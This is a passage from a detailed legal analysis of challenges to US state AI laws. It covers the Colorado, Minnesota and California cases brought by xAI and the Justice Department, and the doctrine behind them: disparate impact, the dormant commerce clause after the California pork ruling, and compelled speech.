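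Colorado never had to answer the argument in court, but it had several possible replies. The most important is that SB 24-205 required reasonable care, not equal results. The employer in the example could ask why the model recommends fewer women. If the model marks applicants down for gaps in their employment history, and those gaps do not predict job performance, the employer could remove that factor for everyone. More women might then get interviews. The employer would still need to compare results for men and women to find the problem, but it would not have to consider any applicant's sex when deciding whom to interview.

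The government could respond that changing a model because of its effects on different groups is already a decision based on race or sex. It could also say that a cautious company would go beyond removing bad factors and make its results match across groups, since that is the safest protection against a lawsuit. The strength of that incentive depends on how easily a company can be held liable. The government said that Colorado's law would impose liability on "statistics alone". In a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims but required plaintiffs to show that a particular policy had caused the disparity, partly to discourage quotas. Colorado could have argued that the word "unlawful" in its definition imposed similar limits. Neither a court nor the attorney general's rules had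 settled the point.

The theory would also apply well beyond Colorado. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact liability in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. If a state cannot make companies responsible for unintended disparities, it is hard to see how Congress can. Barnes & Thornburg noted that the argument could restrict federal agencies as well as states if it succeeds. That might make a judge hesitate, but the administration would probably welcome the result, since Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

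In its other count, the government said the diversity exemption authorised companies to discriminate on purpose. Colorado could reply that the exemption covered only efforts to widen a pool. An employer that uses AI to advertise a job to more women has not rejected any man. The exemption also protected companies only from liability under SB 24-205, so an employer that chose between candidates by race would still have broken federal employment law. The government's best precedent is probably *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to California's constitution because it encouraged landlords to discriminate. But that amendment gave property owners a broad right to refuse buyers and tenants, and Colorado's exemption was far narrower.

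The disparate impact count looks like the more serious of the two. The Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to decisions based on race, most obviously when it ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023. But it has never held that a law against disparate impact violates the Constitution, and the government would have needed a judge to rule that one does.

### Colorado replaces the law

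On the day the government intervened, the parties asked the court to halt the case, saying the legislature might amend or replace the law before it took effect. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved their agreement on 27 April.

His order bars Weiser from opening an investigation or bringing an enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Cooper and colleagues describe the pause as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's text does not limit it to xAI.

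xAI thus got much of what an injunction would have given it without having to prove anything. Chung's reasons were that a pause would save the parties money, use the court's time efficiently and harm nobody. He expressed no view on whether the law was constitutional.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them.

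The new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as predictions, rankings and scores. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) describes the main duties. Developers must give deployers documentation about their systems. Deployers must give consumers specific notices and make further disclosures to anyone who receives an adverse outcome.

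SB 26-189 leaves companies responsible for biased decisions, because general laws against discrimination still apply to an employer or lender that uses software. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). A business that buys a hiring tool therefore cannot use its contract to pass that cost to the vendor.

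The Justice Department could reasonably regard this as a success, since the duty it attacked no longer exists. It is harder to judge how much credit the department deserves. xAI noted on 9 April that nobody had introduced a bill to amend the law in that year's session, and Polis signed the replacement five weeks later, so the lawsuit and the intervention probably helped to break the deadlock. But Polis and Weiser had wanted changes for two years, and the June start date would have put pressure on legislators anyway.

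The case remains open. The government's complaint challenges a duty that Colorado has repealed, so a judge would probably dismiss it as moot unless the government rewrites it. xAI can amend its own complaint under the April order, and its claims about speech and interstate commerce would be easier to redirect at the new disclosure duties. If xAI dropped its equal protection claim, the Justice Department might need a new basis for staying in the case.

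Colorado filed proposed rules for the new law on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. As of 16 November, the court's docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any constitutional claim. Unless something changes, SB 26-189 will take effect on 1 January with the pause still in place, so companies will have legal duties that Weiser cannot yet enforce.

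### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The Minnesota dispute concerns AI tools that turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude image. Minnesota's HF 1606 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original. It passed almost unanimously and took effect on 1 August 2026. Each violation can cost $500,000, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks suits over state AI laws.

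xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. The company did not dispute that the state may act against people who distribute fake nude images without consent, Fortune (2026) reported. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment, partly because it is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of lawful expression along with the images the state may prohibit. xAI says that its image generator, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. Minnesota's lawyers called the product a "marketplace for digital sexual violence".

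The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on 18 August. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes several passages. The department objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part is broader than the federal one because it includes the inner thigh and the breast. The state law would therefore apply to an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and federal law would not. The department also cited the December order and warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security. Gizmodo reported that the department complained of a patchwork of state rules but did not explicitly ask the judge for an injunction.

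States often go further than Congress, so the comparison with federal law does not by itself show that Minnesota's ban is invalid. The swimming-pool example better supports xAI's overbreadth claim, because it describes harmless images that the ban might cover. The warnings about security and a patchwork of state laws only restate the administration's policy.

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's requests three times. On 31 July he declined to issue an emergency order, noting that the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction because of that delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*). A few days later he refused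 to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, called the September decision a defeat for the Justice Department too. That is true of the result, but Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, so he did not reject the department's criticisms of the law.

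On 2 October, however, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted xAI an injunction that puts the ban on hold during the litigation, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This is the most favourable court order so far in either case, but it is temporary and does not strike the law down. Appeals judges normally consider the chance of success before granting such an order, so they may have seen some merit in xAI's case. There is no sign that the Justice Department's filing made the difference. The order also may not protect other companies, since xAI had asked the district court to stop enforcement only against itself.

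### Child safety and the Minnesota filing

The department's choice of case is hard to reconcile with Sacks's statement, when Trump signed the order, that the administration would protect "kids safety". Minnesota's ban also protects adults, so the state does not defend it purely as a child-safety law, but children are central to its case. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office refers in its first sentence to the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine generate. Raw Story cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

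The filing did not breach the order, because the order's child-safety exception applies only to the proposal to Congress. The administration could also say that the example in its filing was a shirtless man, that it did not defend sexual images of children, and that it never asked the judge to block the ban. But it supported xAI, which is trying to stop a statute that covers images of children without making separate provision for them. While the ban is on hold, Minnesota cannot use it against xAI for those images either. State legislators who relied on Sacks's assurance now have good reason to doubt that a child-safety purpose will keep the Justice Department out of court.

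### The second task force

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, mainly to deal with people and companies that misuse AI. The unit that Bondi created in January exists to challenge state laws. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the new group will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as its main link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force". The two groups' work could overlap, because "civil enforcement" is a broad term, but the new group's announced purpose gives it no particular role in suing states.

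## Do state AI laws unlawfully burden interstate commerce?

Most state AI laws probably do not. The dormant commerce clause, a rule courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, bars states from discriminating against that commerce or unduly burdening it. According to the December order, state AI laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", and interstate commerce is the first ground it suggests for the Task Force's lawsuits. But the Supreme Court narrowed the rule in 2023 when it upheld a state law about pork, and most state AI laws look at least as easy to defend as that one.

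Courts have had little chance to apply the rule to AI. xAI's claim against Colorado's original AI law was still undecided in mid-November 2026.

### The three tests

Courts have read the commerce clause as limiting state law even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject, though the clause does not expressly take any power away from the states. Congress can lift that limit by statute because the clause gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

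The oldest part of the rule forbids discrimination against out-of-state business, and a law that discriminates in this way almost always fails. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that barred out-of-state milk that undercut the minimum price New York guaranteed to its own farmers.

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona wanted buyers to know that a grower's high-quality cantaloupes came from the state, so it ordered the company to pack them there instead of at its existing plant nearby in California. The Court held that a state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", meaning the benefits the state expects. This wording favours the states, since a law's burden can somewhat exceed its benefits without being clearly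 excessive. Bullock points out that the Court also stressed that *Pike* did not involve a safety law.

The most disputed test concerns laws that regulate conduct wholly outside the state. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), an Illinois law let the state block takeover bids for certain companies, even when the buyer and the selling shareholders were all in other states. Four justices thought the law reached too far beyond Illinois, and a majority struck it down under *Pike*. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), a Connecticut law required out-of-state beer suppliers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. A supplier that had set its Connecticut price could not freely offer a discount in Massachusetts. The Court objected to state laws whose "practical effect" is to control conduct beyond the state's borders.

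Opponents of state AI laws rely heavily on that phrase. Taken literally, it would threaten many ordinary laws, because a large state's product rules often change what companies make for everyone.

### The California pork case

In 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale there of pork from cruelly confined breeding pigs or their offspring. The law treats confinement as cruel if a pig cannot lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. It requires 24 square feet for each sow, as Courthouse News reported.

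Two farm groups sued. By the producers' figures, cited in The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch’s Ruling Against the Pork Industry Contained a Telling Confession*, Californians eat 13% of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay by Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the challengers put the cost increase at 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total. The farm groups also argued that farmers could not tell where the meat from a particular pig would end up, so the national industry would have to follow California's rule. AI companies now make much the same argument about models.

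The Biden administration argued on the producers' side. Lower courts had dismissed the case before trial, so the justices had to assume the producers' factual claims were true and decide whether they amounted to a constitutional violation.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of the producers' challenge to California's Proposition 12. The producers had conceded that the law did not discriminate, since it imposed the same burdens on Californian farmers, so they relied on the other two tests.

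All nine justices rejected the claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls commerce in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reinterpreted *Baldwin*, *Healy* and a similar case about liquor prices as discrimination cases, in which a state had tried to deprive outsiders of a competitive advantage. He noted that virtually all state laws have ripple effects beyond the state's borders.

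The justices divided over *Pike*. They disagreed about whether the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and about whether judges can weigh such a burden against moral and health benefits:

| Justices | Substantial burden? | Can courts weigh it against these benefits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss |
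| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the *Pike* claim continue |

Five justices thought the burden was substantial, and six thought courts could weigh it against the law's benefits. The producers lost because only four justices held both views.

The four dissenters in the Proposition 12 case would only have let the pork producers continue pursuing one of their claims, as ABA Journal's *Jackson joins 3 conservative dissenters as Supreme Court upholds California’s pig welfare* reported. Supporters of the challenge to AI laws sometimes overstate how close the producers came to winning. Perault and Ramaswamy, for example, write that the dissenters would have invalidated Proposition 12.

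### What survived

The ban on discrimination is intact. *Pike* also survives, but the split makes it less clear what a challenger must now prove under it. When a majority of justices agree on a result but not the reason, lower courts generally follow the narrowest reason that supports it. Law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the narrowest reason here is the one given by Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan, who found no substantial burden.

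Those four justices relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Court allowed Maryland to ban oil producers from running petrol stations. Exxon could sell its stations or leave the state, and the Constitution did not protect its preferred way of doing business. They reasoned that pork producers had at least as much choice, since they could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. If Goldsmith and Volokh are right, an AI company cannot establish a burden merely by showing that it would rather run one national service.

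Part of the rule against regulating outside the state may survive too. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar*, where Illinois had directly regulated sales between people with no connection to the state. He suggested that the limit in such cases might come from the Constitution's division of territory among the states rather than the commerce clause. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, asked which constitutional provision contains that limit.

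In a separate opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected to a "California knows best economic philosophy" and thought that three other constitutional clauses deserved study as possible grounds for challenging state laws, including one that restricts state taxes on imports and exports, according to the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat*. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) draws on some of the same sources to question state AI laws. No other justice joined Kavanaugh's opinion, so a challenger who relied on it would be asking a court to make new law.

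### Internet and technology cases

An older line of cases helps the challengers. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in New York struck down a state ban on sending certain sexual material to minors online. The judge reasoned that a website could not keep out the residents of one state, so New York was in effect regulating the whole country.

That is no longer true of most websites. Companies routinely locate their users to target advertising, detect fraud and obey local laws. Courts had begun to take account of this before the pork case. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit rejected a commerce clause objection to a California rule requiring captions on CNN's online videos, because CNN could offer the captions only to Californians. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court let a state make out-of-state online shops collect its sales tax, partly because software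 could handle the work.

The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* finds evidence of the same shift in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. The Court acknowledged how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. But *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it helps the states only indirectly.

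The challengers' best appeals decision since the pork case came in 2025, when the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law that limited the prices manufacturers could charge wholesalers for certain medicines. The law applied if the medicine eventually reached a Minnesota consumer, even if the sale to the wholesaler took place entirely in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy cite the decision as proof that some courts still enforce a separate ban on regulating outside the state. But it binds federal courts in only seven states, which do not include California, New York or Colorado. The Minnesota law also limited the price of sales made elsewhere, which few AI laws do.

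Direct rulings on technology laws since 2023 are scarce, partly because companies have mostly fought these laws on free speech grounds, but that may change. In July 2026 a federal judge let NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, add a commerce clause claim to its suit over Maryland's online child-safety code. The group argues that websites would have to collect data on where users live or apply Maryland's rules elsewhere, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the claim was sound.

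### One model for every state

Opponents of state AI laws point out that a developer usually trains one model at great expense and offers it everywhere. If California requires a particular test before release, the developer will probably run that test on the model that Texans and Floridians use too. The strictest state then sets the rule for people who cannot vote there. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) describes large states' use of this influence as "regulatory protectionism achieved through market power".

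Perault and Ramaswamy give the fullest version of the argument. Their employer invests in AI start-ups, so it has a stake in the outcome. They argue that AI developers lack the three choices the pork farmers had:

- A developer may be unable to leave a state. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download the model and use it anywhere. A developer could forbid use in New York and still see somebody use it there.
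- Keeping a separate operation for one state may not help. A company that has to describe its model's risks cannot describe only the risks in New York.
- Many AI products are free, so there is no price through which to pass on the cost.

*Pike* weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and they doubt that safety protocols, audits and risk assessments make anyone safer. A malicious developer could complete the paperwork and still release a dangerous product, and a small company might neglect everyday faults while it writes reports about catastrophes. They also cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.

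The point about published weights is the strongest. Goldsmith and Volokh defend state internet laws on the assumption that a company can keep a product out of a state, and on the condition that the law excuses a company that has made reasonable efforts to do so. Their defence would not cover a state that held a developer liable for what strangers did with its published model even though the developer had made such efforts.

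The argument is much weaker for models that companies run on their own computers, including the leading American models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 during a dispute with the country's privacy regulator. A company could similarly block users in one state, although some would get around the block. Perault and Ramaswamy also concede that a judge might regard free access as just another preferred way of doing business. *Exxon* weakens their point about start-ups, because the Court said in that case that the clause does not protect particular companies from burdensome rules.

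By April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault were less confident that courts could resolve the matter. In *The Evidence Gap* (2026), they accepted that states rarely write AI laws to favour local companies and that judges almost never have good data on costs and benefits. They noted that a law might survive *Pike* even if it cost $2 for every $1 of benefit. They hoped the Commerce evaluation, by then overdue, would supply some of the missing evidence.

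Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes preemption of state AI laws. In Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges*, he called the theory a "flimsy" reading "cooked up by venture capitalists". That does not answer the argument about published weights, but he was right that the reading was recent and came largely from investors. Start-ups had also sought legal support for it. Nine days before Trump signed the order, Arnold & Porter sent a start-up lobby a memorandum on how the clause might limit state AI laws, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

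### Is a patchwork itself a burden?

The order's objection is more to having fifty sets of rules than to any one statute. That is a reasonable complaint to make to Congress, which could replace them with one set. It is poorly suited to a lawsuit because a judge reviews a particular law. If ten states each require a slightly different report, the cost of the tenth may be small even when the total cost is large, and it is unclear which state's law the judge should strike down.

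The challengers have some precedent. In 1987 the Supreme Court said it had invalidated laws for "subjecting activities to inconsistent regulations". The clearest example is *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which the Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring lorries to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver travelling between the two states would have had to stop and change them.

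State AI laws could conflict with each other. One state might require a chatbot to give a warning that another state forbids, and a company that could not tell where its users were could not lawfully serve both states. Transparency laws rarely conflict in this way, because a company can satisfy two of them by publishing everything that either requires.

Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that inconsistency is still a separate test. Companies that operate nationally already follow different state rules on tax, privacy and injuries, and the majority in the pork case did not mention inconsistency when it described the doctrine. They think a court should count the cost of differing rules as part of the *Pike* burden. The Harvard Law Review essay likewise argues that differences among state laws are not in themselves a constitutional injury, and that a challenger needs concrete evidence that compliance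 is infeasible or far too costly.

The states can also argue that their AI laws do not protect local companies from outsiders. California's argument is particularly strong because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and can lobby the legislature that regulates them. With its pork law, by contrast, California's voters could impose costs on farmers who had no say, since nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The argument is weaker for New York and Colorado, where the largest developers are mostly outsiders. Those states have to rely on the fact that their laws treat local and outside companies equally.

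Some critics of state AI laws have started to look for another legal theory. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* acknowledges that the pork decision made the dormant commerce clause less useful, and proposes that courts first ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* maintains that the clause still matters because AI has closer ties to interstate commerce than "pencils or pork bellies". AI's ties may be closer, but the pork market was also national.

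### A safety-framework law under each test

Suppose a state law covers any company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and offers an advanced AI model to the state's residents. The company must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests the model for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds one. California's SB 53 is broadly similar.

The law does not discriminate, because a local developer has to publish the same document as a distant one. This would be true even if every company large enough to be covered were based in another state. In *Exxon*, the burden fell entirely on out-of-state companies because no oil company produced or refined petroleum in Maryland, and the Court still found no discrimination. The law would discriminate if the state exempted companies with headquarters there. Bullock, who expects the main AI safety laws to survive, thinks that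 kind of exemption would probably be unconstitutional.

Under *Pike*, the challenger would first have to show a substantial burden. Suppose the framework costs $5 million a year, a hypothetical figure that is probably too high. That is at most 1% of any covered company's revenue. In the pork case, the producers put their cost increase at 9.2%, and five of the nine justices saw a substantial burden. A challenger with much smaller costs might not persuade even those five. Bullock notes that leading companies already publish such protocols, so the additional cost for some developers may be close to nothing.

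The challenger would then argue that the document does little for safety. The state could reply that outsiders can use it to spot weak testing, and that residents would be among the victims of a catastrophe. A judge who agreed with the challenger might still uphold the law. Bullock thinks a federal court is unlikely to replace a legislature's judgement on such a question with its own.

The drafting matters most under the third test. The company may have tested the model in Seattle and written the framework in Austin, and people everywhere can read what it publishes. After the pork decision, these out-of-state effects alone do not make the law invalid. The state requires the document because the company chose to offer the model to the state's residents, a connection that Illinois lacked in *Edgar*. Unlike Minnesota's drug law, this law also does not regulate the price or terms of sales in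 other states.

Two changes would make the law more vulnerable. First, if it covered any developer whose model somebody else brought into the state, it could reach a company with no business there. Perault and Ramaswamy make this objection to the version of New York's RAISE Act passed by the legislature in 2025, because it applied to models deployed in the state without specifying who had to deploy them. Second, a ban on releasing unsafe models would impose a much larger burden than a duty to publish. A developer that could not safely release its weights in one state might have to withhold them from the whole country. Even then, a court would have to weigh that burden against the danger the state was trying to prevent.

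### Republican states' technology laws

A court that accepted the challengers' theory would have to apply it to every state, so some conservatives object that a victory over California or Colorado would endanger laws they support. Texas, for example, requires age checks on pornographic websites. Texas and Florida have restricted how social media companies remove posts, and trade groups challenged those laws partly under the dormant commerce clause. Texas also has an AI statute that, according to Ropes & Gray, requires some disclosures to consumers and bans systems built to discriminate unlawfully.

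These laws affect national services too. A social media company would rather have one moderation policy, just as an AI developer would rather have one model. Goldsmith and Volokh show how closely the cases match by replacing pork in the Court's reasoning with internet platforms that remove posts because of their viewpoint. The company can change its policy everywhere, change it for Texans only, or leave Texas. If a court struck down California's law because a company preferred to offer a single national product, Texas would have trouble defending its own.

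The administration could try to distinguish the two by pointing out that a platform can adjust its moderation for one state, while a developer cannot adjust a model's weights after publishing them. That would protect Texas, but the administration would also have to abandon its challenge to most laws on models that companies run themselves.

Conservatives also have a reason to want courts to limit state laws. Kavanaugh warned in the pork case that states could use access to their markets to impose their views on each other, and his examples included a ban on goods from employers that do not pay for abortions. A conservative who fears that might accept some limits on Texas in exchange for limits on California. But Justice Clarence Thomas has long argued that the dormant commerce clause has no basis in the Constitution, and Justice Antonin Scalia thought that judges were unfit to do *Pike* balancing.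 The Task Force would have to ask conservative judges to expand a doctrine that many of them distrust. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a statute that displaced state AI safety laws and left Texas's age checks alone.

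## Do transparency laws violate AI companies' free speech rights?

Most transparency laws probably do not violate AI companies' free speech rights, as long as they only require a developer to disclose facts about its own product. Laws that require predictions or opinions are more likely to do so. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as to silence them. The December order therefore directs the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws that compel disclosures "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment".

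The Commerce Department can only give its opinion on whether transparency laws violate AI companies' free speech rights, and courts have barely begun to rule on the question. The main case so far is xAI's challenge to a California law on training data. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI's appeal appears to be pending.

### How courts review compelled speech

In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. The principle extends to statements of fact, yet companies have to print ingredients on food and list the side effects of medicines, and courts accept most duties of this kind. The outcome usually depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

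| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the law dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Either side may win |
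| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law survives |

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate information from customers.

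The Court made the lenient test harder to use in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five justices refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". But the majority wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Both sides in a dispute over an AI law can therefore cite the case.

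Lower courts have not settled what "uncontroversial" means. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. Later decisions blocked cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because the science was in dispute. That approach would help AI developers, since experts disagree about many of AI's risks.

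Neither lenient test applies if the speech is not commercial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required large platforms to report how they moderated posts in categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A district judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 September 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief supporting X. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny because the reports required companies to discuss "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in categories the state had chosen. The judges suggested, however, that California could require platforms to publish their existing moderation policies.

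### What California asks developers to publish

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that are available to Californians, including those released since 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary has to cover. In condensed form, they are:

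- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range, and their types;
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
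- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated;
- how the datasets further the system's purpose.

A developer might write, for example, that it trained its model on several trillion words of public web pages and licensed news articles, collected up to March 2025, and that it removed duplicates and spam, but it would not have to release the articles. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that developers do not have to publish source code or model weights either. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures.

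### The ruling on xAI's three claims

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short disclosure that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company won one preliminary point, its right to bring the case. xAI clearly intended to disclose nothing further, and California would not promise to leave it alone.

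xAI argued for strict scrutiny, and Bernal accepted that as the starting point for a law that makes a company speak directly to the public. But he found that the speech was probably commercial. He relied on the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which treated disclosures about the prices of particular drugs as commercial speech. He reasoned that training-data summaries likewise help people choose between products, since someone with medical questions might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data.

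xAI also argued that California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them. It pointed to a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". That phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and Bernal found nothing in the statute itself that tried to steer a model's answers.

Bernal then applied intermediate scrutiny. He was inclined to think that the disclosures might pass *Zauderer*, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. By Bernal's account, xAI had argued for *Zauderer*, which is easier for a law to pass, yet the company was denied an injunction even under the stricter test. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from such a summary. He added that evidence might later show that the summaries have little value,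 or that the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood.

**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Bernal agreed that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from what the rest of the industry knows. xAI did not allege that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its methods of cleaning them were distinctive, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

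xAI may be able to repair this claim by describing its data to the court under seal. It would then have a helpful precedent from 2002, when a federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The comparison is imperfect, because the tobacco companies were protecting recipes and AB 2013 asks only for a summary.

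A law is too vague to satisfy due process if companies cannot tell what it requires. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" and that its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal observed that xAI used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and he thought the list of twelve topics gave enough guidance. He left open whether "training" data differs from "development" data. He also declined to decide whether a developer must report on systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not said that it licenses any.

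### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered on 15 July that the law concerns "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

Several outside groups want the Ninth Circuit to use a more lenient test than Bernal did. The Knight Institute's brief, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also supports California, on behalf of 28 scholars and civil society groups. In a summary of that brief, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) adds that xAI has already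 complied without apparent harm to its business. That is a good argument against an urgent injunction, though xAI can reply that its published disclosure has little detail and that California may demand more.

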